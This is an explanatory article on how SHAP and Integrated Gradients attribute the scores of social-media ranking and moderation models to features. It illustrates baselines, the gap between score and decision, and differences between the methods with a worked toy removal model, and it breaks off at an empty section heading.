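# Feature attribution for ranking and moderation models: what SHAP and Integrated Gradients can and cannot show about a decision

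## What is being explained when a post is ranked, demoted or removed?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. It takes the number that the model computed for one input, such as a post on a social network, and divides it among the parts of that input. Two widely used methods appeared in 2017. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which applies a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which adds up a neural network's sensitivity to each part of the input along a straight line between two inputs.

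A post goes through several steps before it is ranked high in a feed, ranked low or removed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, as people normally use them, explain the output of one model at one of those steps. They produce a list of features with numbers beside them, which appeals to platforms because it looks like an answer for an author who wants to know why a post was removed, but whether it answers that question depends on what the numbers describe.

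### From features to a decision

Before a model can process a post, software has to turn the post into features, the separate inputs the model uses in its computation. A feature may be a column in a table, such as the number of friends who liked the post. In a model that classifies text, the features are usually tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In some newer feed rankers, they are items in a user's history, such as a like or a reply. Twitter's 2023 ranker used table features. Engineers had defined hundreds of them by hand, including whether a post contained images and how many followers its author had, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. The company, now called X, has since dropped these hand-defined features. Its May 2026 documentation for the "For You" feed describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that works from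 the record of what a user liked, replied to and shared.

The model uses the features to compute a score, or often several, such as the probability that a reader will like the post or that the post breaks a rule. X's model outputs about fifteen probabilities per post, one for each thing a reader might do with it, from liking it to reporting it. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for blocks, mutes and reports, and adds up the results. Further code then lowers the scores of posts whose authors already appear in the feed and adjusts those of posts from accounts the reader does not follow. Because such a system produces several scores, anyone who runs SHAP on it must first choose whether to explain the probability of a report, the weighted sum or the adjusted sum.

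The decision is what the system does with the score: it ranks the post, demotes it (shows it lower down or to fewer people) or removes it. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026, describes the sequence for posts from friends, Pages and groups. The software gathers the available posts, except those already flagged for breaking the rules. A lightweight model then picks about 500 of them, and "integrity processes" reduce the distribution of problematic content. Other models make predictions about each remaining post, such as how likely the reader is to scroll past it. The system calculates a relevance score and sorts the posts by it, but also tries to mix content types so that several videos do not appear in a row. A video could therefore appear far down the feed, or not at all, because of a flag, the lightweight model, an integrity process, a low relevance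 score or the rule about mixing. An attribution of the relevance score can help explain a low score, but it would not reveal any of the other causes.

Moderation has the same gap between score and decision. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and "a separate system" that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers, so the same prediction can lead to different outcomes. Under its guideline *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards*, Meta reduces exposure to posts that its systems predict are likely violations, and removes a post once it has confirmed the violation. Meta is moving towards AI-first enforcement, but according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), people still make the most complex and high-impact decisions, including the final decision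 on appeals against disabled accounts. If a reviewer removed the post, an attribution of the model's score explains at most how the post reached the reviewer.

The rule that turns a score into a decision can also change while the model stays the same. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence" before taking content down (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). After such a change, a post that would previously have come down can stay up, even though its text and score are the same. The company that sets the threshold may also be different from the one that produces the score. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services that sell moderation scores and recommended that the providers give better guidance on setting thresholds.

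In ranking, the weights play a role similar to a threshold's. Platforms adjust them often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted about Twitter's earlier code release, so a post can change position even if every prediction about it stays the same. X added its working weights to the public code in August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. It also began testing a tool that shows people the labels on their accounts or posts that might limit visibility, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*. If such a label takes effect after the engagement model has run, no analysis of predicted engagement will reveal it.

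### A post that scores 0.9

Real moderation models have far too many inputs to check by hand, so consider an invented one with two. Let t be an estimate of how toxic the text is and r a report rate, both running from 0 to 1. The model computes

f(t, r) = 0.2 + 0.3t + 0.1r + 0.3t²r

and the platform removes every post that scores 0.7 or more. The post in question has t = 1 and r = 1. It scores 0.9, and the platform removes it.

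The first three terms are simple: every post starts at 0.2, toxicity adds up to 0.3 and reports add up to 0.1. The last term is an interaction. It adds something only when toxicity and reports are both above zero, so reports count for more against toxic text than against harmless text. Setting each input to its lowest or highest value gives four cases:

| Toxicity t | Report rate r | Score | Decision |
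|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | stays up |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | stays up |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | stays up |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | removed |

The score rises by 0.7 from the first row to the last, which equals the threshold only by coincidence. Toxicity alone accounts for 0.3 of the rise and reports alone for 0.1. The remaining 0.3 comes from the two together, and a method that assigns one number to each feature needs a rule for dividing it between them.

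### What an attribution is

An attribution is the number such a method assigns to one feature as its share of the model's output. It has meaning only relative to a baseline, a reference input that the method compares with the actual input. Sundararajan and colleagues build the baseline into their definition because, they argue, people who blame something for an outcome implicitly imagine the outcome without it. They suggest a black picture as the baseline for an image and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that represent the words. SHAP, in Lundberg and Lee's account, starts from the output one would expect without knowing any of the features. In practice, this is usually the model's average output over background data, a sample of inputs used instead of a single baseline. Both methods satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between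 the output and the baseline output. For the removed post, with t = r = 0 as the baseline, the shares of toxicity and reports must add up to 0.7.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), shows how much the baseline matters with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each feature half the credit. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the second feature gets all of it, because the first has the same value in the baseline and the input. Both results are correct, because they compare the same model's prediction with different baselines. A user who is told that toxicity "contributed 0.4" to their post's score should ask whether the post was compared with an empty post, an average post or one that narrowly stayed up.

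SHAP and Integrated Gradients explain one case at a time. Other methods explain a whole model, such as SAGE, which divides the model's predictive performance over a dataset among its features. A feature's importance to the whole model can easily differ from its contribution to one score. For example, reports may be among a moderation model's most useful inputs and still contribute nothing to the score of a post that nobody reported, if the baseline is also a post without reports.

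An attribution can also be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model does, or by its plausibility, which is how well it matches the reasons a person would give. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a test that favours plausibility, in which researchers draw a box around the object in a photograph and measure how much of the attribution falls inside it. They object that the surroundings may also contribute to the prediction. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf. If the network did use the leaf, an explanation confined to the butterfly would be plausible but unfaithful. The same can happen with text. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services frequently relied on words for group identity, such as "black", to predict hate speech. A faithful attribution for such a model would put weight on the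 identity word, which an auditor needs to see even though it may look absurd to whoever wrote the post.

### Three questions in one "why"

The question "Why was my post demoted?" can mean at least three things, and an author, an engineer and an official checking compliance with a legal duty to give reasons may not mean the same one.

Asking why a post was removed may mean asking what moved its score away from the baseline, which is the question an attribution answers. For the removed post, an attribution divides the rise from 0.2 to 0.9 between toxicity and reports. It does not depend on the removal threshold. If the platform raised the threshold to 0.95, the post would stay up, but every attribution of its score would be the same.

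The post's author may instead want to know what change of input would have altered the decision. A counterfactual states what the output or decision would have been had a given input been different. With toxicity at 1, the example score is 0.5 + 0.4r, so any report rate below 0.5 would have kept the post up. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of features for which changing all of them to chosen alternative values changes the decision, but changing only some of them does not. If the alternative value is zero, the removed post has two such explanations, toxicity alone and report rate alone.

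Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed an example in which the feature with the largest attribution has no effect on the decision. Three features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, all equal 1, the score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, and the system acts when the score is at least 1. The score is 22, of which SHAP assigns 10 to A₃ and 6 to each of the others. A₃ has no effect on the decision because the score is at least 1 without it whenever A₁ or A₂ is present, and A₃ adds nothing when both are absent.

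The three authors also used SHAP to explain the yes-or-no decision instead of the score, and A₃ dropped to zero as expected. But A₁ and A₂ each received one half, as they also do under a different rule that requires both to be present. Changing just one of them reverses the decision under that rule but not under the original, so someone hoping to get a post restored could not learn from the weights whether one edit would be enough. This seems a more serious limitation than the choice of output, since no adjustment of the threshold removes it.

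A post's rank depends on the other posts as well as its own features. X designed its ranker so that a post's predicted probabilities do not depend on which other posts are in the batch, but the post can still move down the list when higher-scoring posts are added, even if none of its own features change.

Finally, the question may be about what caused the decision outside the model. The report rate of the removed post could be 1 because many readers separately took offence or because a group organised a reporting campaign. The toxicity estimate could be high because the author insulted someone or because the author quoted an insult in order to object to it. The model receives t = 1 and r = 1 in all of these situations, so the score, the attributions and the counterfactuals are also the same. Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which changes a system's inputs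 and observes its decisions, shows what drives the system but does not necessarily reveal causes outside it. Sarpong and Commey add that most attributions describe associations relative to a chosen reference, and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. The platform would have to examine who sent the reports and when to find out whether a campaign led to the removal, and it would need a record of the threshold in force that day to find out whether a policy change did.

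## How does SHAP divide a score among features?

In the example post, toxicity and reports together raise the score by 0.3 more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP splits that 0.3 equally between them. The rule for this split comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a measure of a player's expected marginal worth to "a coalition formed at random". In SHAP, the players are features, a coalition is a set of features that count as present, and the payoff is the model's output.

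### The Shapley formula and its axioms

The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, including the empty set. M is the total number of features and |S| is the number in S. The value function v gives the output when only the features in S count as present, so the second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins S. The first bracket is a weight. If someone puts all M features in a random order, it is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore describes an average: add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes when i arrives, and average that change over all possible orders.

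Shapley derived the formula from axioms, properties that a fair division ought to have. Modern accounts, such as Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, usually list four:

- Efficiency: this is the game-theory name for completeness, with the output when no features are present as the baseline output.
- Symmetry: two features get the same value if adding one always changes the output by as much as adding the other.
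- Dummy: a feature gets zero if adding it never changes the output.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values under those two.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee argued for SHAP using efficiency, a version of the dummy axiom, and consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before. They claimed that these conditions made symmetry unnecessary. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that symmetry is still needed. In their counterexample, a model multiplies three features, all equal to 1, and the attribution rule always adds the features in the same order. The last feature gets all the credit, because the product is zero until that feature is added.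 This rule satisfies all of Lundberg and Lee's conditions but differs from the Shapley value, which gives each feature a third of the credit.

### Filling in absent features

A game theorist can ask what two players would earn without a third, but a moderation model that requires both a toxicity estimate and a report rate cannot compute a score from toxicity alone. One older technique, which Lundberg and Lee call Shapley regression values, works around this by training a separate model on every subset of features. This takes a lot of compute, and it brings in models that were not used to score the post.

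SHAP keeps the original model and supplies values for the absent features. In interventional SHAP, the present features keep their values from the explained input and the absent ones take theirs from a baseline. With background data, the software repeats this for every background input and averages the outputs. Conditional SHAP uses values that are likely given the present features, which can produce different attributions when features are correlated. Both methods are called SHAP, so the name alone doesn't identify which one someone used. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that Lundberg and Lee defined their values with conditional expectations, but their general-purpose algorithm assumes that features are independent, so in practice it uses the interventional method.

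Shapley's theorem guarantees a unique division for each value function but does not help anyone choose the value function. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of Shapley values in use makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That seems a little strong, since the theorem still rules out every other division once the value function is fixed, but the variety does make "the only fair attribution" a poor description of a SHAP value. Sundararajan and Najmi also prove a separate uniqueness result for the version with a single baseline, using axioms about the model itself, though this result takes the baseline as given. One of the axioms requires that switching a temperature feature from Celsius to Fahrenheit leave its attribution unchanged.

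### The removed post, from three baselines

With t = r = 0 as the baseline, the value function for the example post is the table of four scores: 0.2 with neither feature present, 0.5 with toxicity only, 0.3 with reports only and 0.9 with both. There are two possible orders. If toxicity arrives first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, and reports then raise it from 0.5 to 0.9. If reports arrive first, they raise the score by 0.1 and toxicity raises it by 0.6. Averaging gives

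toxicity: (0.3 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.45

reports: (0.1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.25

and the two add up to 0.7, as completeness requires.

The same example shows why the axioms allow only one answer. The rise above 0.2 is the sum of three simpler games: the first adds 0.3 whenever toxicity is present, the second adds 0.1 whenever reports are present, and the third adds 0.3 only when both are. Reports are a dummy in the first game, so toxicity gets the full 0.3, and reports likewise get the full 0.1 from the second, where toxicity is the dummy. The two features are interchangeable in the third, so each gets 0.15. By linearity, these shares add up to 0.45 for toxicity and 0.25 for reports. The uniqueness proof works in essentially the same way, because any value function is a sum of such games, each contributing a fixed amount only when every feature in a particular set is present.

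The attributions change if the baseline is t = 1, r = 0, an equally toxic post that nobody has reported. Toxicity is the same in the baseline and the input, so it gets 0. Reports get the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.9, which is 0.4. If the background data consist of these two baselines in equal numbers, the attributions are the averages, 0.225 for toxicity and 0.325 for reports. Reports have become the larger contributor, although the post and the model have not changed.

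This sensitivity can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know only about things they can change. A bank could choose a baseline that matches the applicant's age, so that age gets no credit. A platform could likewise treat reports as outside the author's control and use t = 0, r = 1 as the baseline. Toxicity would then get 0.6 and reports would get 0. An author who received that explanation would need to know that the platform had excluded reports in advance, because the zero does not mean that reports had no effect on the score.

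### Explaining the removal instead of the score

SHAP can also explain the decision directly if we replace the score with a function that equals 1 when the score is at least 0.7 and 0 otherwise. From the baseline t = r = 0, this function equals 1 with both features and 0 with only one or neither. In each order, the feature added second raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik used the same calculation in 1954 to measure a voter's power as the fraction of orders in which that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

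| Output explained | Baseline | Toxicity | Reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | t = 0, r = 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Score | t = 1, r = 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score | t = 0, r = 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Removal | t = 0, r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Removal | t = 1, r = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Removal | t = 0, r = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All six rows are exact Shapley values for the same post and model. The choice of baseline and output determines the values, and these two choices matter more here than anything in the formula.

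An attribution of the removal, unlike one of the score, depends on the threshold. With the baseline still at t = r = 0, lowering the threshold to 0.4 gives toxicity all the credit, because a toxic post now comes down without any reports. At 0.25 either feature alone is enough for removal, yet each again gets 0.5, which is the ambiguity that Fernández-Loría and colleagues pointed out. At 0.95 the post stays up and both features get zero, which is little help to an engineer who wants to see how close the post came to removal. Attributing the score is usually better for that. Attributing the removal is better for checking whether a feature affected whether the post crossed the threshold.

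### Probability or log-odds

Many classifiers compute log-odds before converting them to a probability. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5, negative below it and positive above. For classifiers, Sarpong and Commey define the output to be explained as this kind of unconverted number. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used log-odds when they tested SHAP explanations of predicted loan defaults in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*.

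Attributions differ between the probability and log-odds scales because equal steps in probability are not equal steps in log-odds. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 2.2 to the log-odds, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 2.4. In the example, the four scores are −1.39, 0, −0.85 and 2.20 in log-odds. SHAP attributes 2.22 to toxicity and 1.37 to reports, so toxicity's share of the total is 62 per cent, compared with 64 per cent on the probability scale.

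That is a small difference, and with only two features the larger contributor is always the same on both scales. With three features the order can reverse. Suppose a model outputs 0.02 with only feature a present, 0.01 with only b, 0.5 with a and c, and 0.6 with b and c. The attribution of a minus that of b is the average of two differences in output, a alone minus b alone and a with c minus b with c. On the probability scale this is (0.01 − 0.10) / 2, so b is ahead by 0.045. On the log-odds scale it is (0.70 − 0.41) / 2, so a is ahead by about 0.15.

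SHAP values for log-odds cannot be converted afterwards into SHAP values for a probability. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) notes that there is "no simple way to adjust the Shapley values" for a non-linear change to the output. To report contributions to a probability, you have to run SHAP on the probability. Attributing the removal decision instead of the score avoids this problem, because a probability threshold of 0.7 is equivalent to a log-odds threshold of 0.85, so the same posts pass either one.

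### Estimating the values for many features

The example needs four model runs. A model with M features has 2ᴹ coalitions, which is about a million for 20 features and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Each coalition needs a separate run for every background input. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) notes that exact computation is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast for every model as the number of features grows.

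Shapley values are easy to compute when a model's output is a weighted sum of features. The interventional Shapley value of each feature is then its weight times the difference between its value and its average in the background data, as Chen and colleagues show. X's ranker combines its predicted probabilities in a sum of this kind, so if the probabilities are the features, this formula gives the exact contribution of each to the weighted sum. It does not explain why the predicted probability of a report was high, because a neural network produced that probability.

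For other models, permutation sampling estimates the average in the formula from randomly drawn feature orders. For each order, the software starts from the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. It runs the model after each switch and credits the change in output to the feature just switched. It then averages each feature's credits over all the orders drawn. According to *Selective Explanations* (2024), m orders of d features take md + 1 runs, so ten orders of 100 features take 1,001. The estimates are right on average, but any one set contains sampling noise. Because the credits in every order add up to the full difference from the baseline, a set of attributions can satisfy completeness exactly and still be a bad estimate.

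Using each order together with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that one such pair gives the exact values if features interact at most two at a time. The example post has only two features, so an order and its reverse cover every possible order. In one of their tests, two of five features interacted only with each other, and the other three interacted in a more complicated way. A single pair of orders gave the exact values for the first two features but gave one of the others 1.48 when its true value was 0.60.

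KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It draws coalitions, runs the model on each after filling in the absent features, and fits a sum with one coefficient per feature to the outputs. The coefficients are the attributions. For this to work, each coalition S needs the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which in practice means that the fitted sum must match the model's output exactly for both.

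In the example, that leaves only two coalitions to fit, toxicity alone and reports alone, with equal weight. They add 0.3 and 0.1 to the baseline, but the coefficients must add up to 0.7. The least-squares solution splits the remaining 0.3 equally between the two features, which again gives 0.45 for toxicity and 0.25 for reports.

KernelSHAP is exact if it uses every coalition and approximate if it uses a sample. Running the model usually takes longer than the regression, so the running time depends mainly on the number of sampled coalitions. For small inputs, it makes sense to go through the coalitions systematically. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) notes that sampling with replacement can remain inaccurate even after 2ᴹ draws, when running each coalition once would have given the exact answer.

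Neither sampling method is clearly better. In a test with ten features, Mayer and Wüthrich found smaller errors per sample with paired orders than with paired coalitions. But a pair of orders took 20 evaluations, compared with two for a pair of coalitions. After adjusting for this, they favoured KernelSHAP, which samples coalitions.

### TreeSHAP

Tree ensembles add up the outputs of many decision trees, and this structure makes it possible to compute exact SHAP values quickly. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes the method, TreeSHAP, in full. TreeSHAP follows the branch the input would take when a split uses a present feature. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it.

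Doing this separately for each coalition would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP instead goes through the tree once and tracks what proportion of the coalitions of each size reaches each leaf. The sizes matter because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on them. Because Shapley values are linear, TreeSHAP can then add up the results for all the trees. The time grows with TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the maximum number of leaves and D the maximum depth. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later removed one factor of D. *Explainable AI for Trees* estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to get precise attributions for its kidney-disease data, which had 333 features.

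An earlier method for trees, by Saabas, was also fast, but it considered features only in the order the tree splits on them. Lundberg and colleagues showed the problem with two small trees for disease risk. One outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The other is the same but adds 10 whenever there is a cough, and it splits on cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, Saabas's method gives cough 40 in the first tree but 25 in the second, although the second depends on cough more. SHAP gives it 30 in the first and 35 in the second. The researchers also asked 34 people to divide the risk in the first tree between the symptoms, and the most popular answer was an equal split, which is also SHAP's answer. This is evidence that SHAP's answer is plausible, but the argument for preferring SHAP is that Saabas's method is inconsistent, meaning it can give a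 feature less credit when the model depends on it more.

TreeSHAP's values are exact only for the chosen value function, so two engineers who run it on the same post can get different exact values. One version fills in missing features using training-example counts, which is not the same as using a baseline. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked what this method assumes about the data, Lundberg replied that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". The interventional version sends the explained input and a background input down each tree together. Its running time grows with TRL, where R is the number of background inputs. *Explainable AI for Trees* used 200.

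### Masking text

It is less clear what it means for a word to be absent than for a report rate to be zero. In models that work from word counts, LIME, an older explanation method that Lundberg and Lee build on, sets the word's count to zero. For a model that processes words in order, the software has to delete the token or replace it with a neutral placeholder. These two methods can produce different scores. Deleting "not" from "you are not stupid" leaves an insult, while using a placeholder leaves a sentence with a gap, and such sentences may never have appeared in the model's training data.

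The calculation also takes a lot of computation for text. A post of 60 tokens has about 10¹⁸ coalitions, and 200 sampled orders would take 12,001 runs of the classifier. Masking tokens in groups, such as phrases or sentences, takes far fewer runs. Five sentences have only 32 coalitions, so their values can be computed exactly. But grouping changes the players in the game, which can change how the score is divided. Suppose that a classifier outputs 1 if a post contains all three words of a particular threat and 0 otherwise. If each word is a feature, each of the three gets a third. If the first two words are grouped into a phrase, the phrase gets half and the remaining word's share rises from a third to half.

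Lundberg and Lee proposed a faster approximation for neural networks, Deep SHAP, which works backwards through the network and divides the credit layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the result depends on how the network computes its output. If a network multiplies two features and then multiplies the product by a third, Deep SHAP gives a quarter of the credit to each of the first two and half to the third. If another network multiplies the same features but uses a different one last, it outputs the same score for every input, but Deep SHAP gives half the credit to that feature instead.

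## How does Integrated Gradients divide a score?

Unlike Deep SHAP, Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions to any two networks that output the same score for every input. It relies only on gradients, which depend on the function a network computes and not on the order of its calculations. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance. They also wanted the method to satisfy sensitivity, which requires a feature to get some credit if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The gradient at the input alone can fail this requirement.

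### Why one gradient is not enough

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each feature. Each slope measures how fast the output changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. In the example model, the slopes are

toxicity: ∂f/∂t = 0.3 + 0.6tr

reports: ∂f/∂r = 0.1 + 0.3t²

For the removed post, where t = r = 1, the slopes are 0.9 and 0.4, so lowering the toxicity estimate from 1 to 0.99 would lower the score by about 0.009. For a neural network, software can compute all the slopes in one backward pass, even with thousands of features.

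Multiplying each slope by the feature's distance from the baseline can give attributions that don't add up to the change in score. With t = r = 0 as the baseline, toxicity gets 0.9 and reports get 0.4, for a total of 1.3, but the score rose by only 0.7. The total is too high because the slopes are steeper near the removed post than near the baseline, and this calculation uses the slopes at the post for the whole distance.

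The error can also go in the other direction. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then saturates, meaning it stays flat. At x = 2 its slope is zero, so the calculation gives no credit to x, even though x is the only feature. Something similar happens in classifiers that convert log-odds to a probability p, because the slope of that conversion is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so gradients of the probability can be tiny for the posts whose probabilities are closest to 0 or 1.

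### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated Gradients averages each slope over the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and then multiplies by the distance the feature travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets an attribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full rise in the output.

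Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the model's output at point α on the line, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum of the features' slopes, each multiplied by that feature's distance:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), the output minus the baseline output, on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right.

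Integrated Gradients cannot explain the removal decision directly, although SHAP can, because the proof needs a function without jumps. The decision is 0 until the score reaches 0.7, about 83 per cent of the way along the line, and 1 afterwards. Its slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so both features would get zero even though the output changed from 0 to 1. The outputs of tree ensembles also jump, so the standard method does not suit them either.

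For a neural network, software replaces the integral with a sum over m points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking whether the attributions add up to the difference in output, and using more steps if the totals do not match. For the removed post, ten steps give toxicity 0.531 and reports 0.216, a total of 0.747 instead of 0.7. A hundred steps give 0.705.

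This check can reveal errors that other tests miss. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of steps from 50 to 1,000 for a text model. The gap in the total shrank until about 300 steps, but tests that removed the highest-ranked words gave almost the same results throughout. This suggests that the ranking of words stabilizes at fewer steps than the attribution values do. As with sampled SHAP values, a correct total doesn't guarantee that each attribution is accurate. It also doesn't show that the baseline was a sensible choice, because exact attributions add up for any baseline.

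### Why the removed post gets different numbers from SHAP

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), toxicity and reports both equal α. The slopes are therefore 0.3 + 0.6α² for toxicity and 0.1 + 0.3α² for reports. The average of α² between 0 and 1 is one third, which gives

toxicity: 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5

reports: 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2

SHAP gave 0.45 and 0.25 for the same post, model and baseline. The whole difference comes from the interaction term:

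| Term | Rise in score | Integrated Gradients: toxicity / reports | SHAP: toxicity / reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3t | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 |
| 0.1r | 0.1 | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.1 |
| 0.3t²r | 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.45 / 0.25 |

The slope of t²r is 2tr for toxicity and t² for reports. On the line, where t = r = α, these are 2α² and α², so toxicity's slope is always twice as large and toxicity gets two thirds of the credit. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the general rule that, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. Both methods' attributions add up to the score, and neither set contains a calculation error.

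The two methods correspond to different routes across a square, from the baseline at one corner to the input at the opposite corner. SHAP averages the two routes along the edges, so it needs only the scores at the four corners. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal, so its result depends on how the model scores intermediate posts, such as one that is half as toxic and half as heavily reported. If the baseline and the input differ in only one feature, there is only one route, so the methods must agree. With the baseline t = 1, r = 0, for example, both attribute 0.4 to reports and 0 to toxicity.

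### Is one of the splits better?

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer the gradient-based split for continuous inputs. In their example, a model multiplies the hundredth power of one feature by a second feature, and both features equal 2. The Shapley value gives each feature half the credit, a split they call "unsophisticated". Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 100/101 of it.

This is persuasive when the values between the baseline and the input can occur, as they can for a toxicity estimate, but less so for a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a post contains a link. If t is such a feature, coded as 0 or 1, it equals its own square, so replacing t²r with tr in a model would not change any real post's score. Integrated Gradients would still split the interaction 2 to 1 for t²r and evenly for tr. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the two functions differ at fractional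 values of t, which no post has.

Integrated Gradients also depends on the scale engineers choose for a feature. Suppose they replace toxicity t with u = t² and rewrite the formula so that every post keeps its score. The interaction becomes 0.3ur, and Integrated Gradients now gives 0.45 to toxicity and 0.25 to reports, the same as SHAP. SHAP's numbers do not change because the scores at the corners are the same.

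Sundararajan and colleagues compare the methods on a model that outputs the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature half because the output stays at zero until both are above zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". The preference depends on the change someone has in mind. Lowering the second feature from 3 to 2 has no effect, but lowering it to 0 brings the output down to 0.

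Axioms alone do not determine which attribution method to use. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally, but they noted that averaging over several paths, as the Shapley value does, also satisfies their axioms. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. In response, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) presented four new sets of axioms, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a class of methods. Since the Shapley value has a uniqueness theorem too, choosing between the methods means choosing between axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it improbable that one method is best.

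### From embeddings to words

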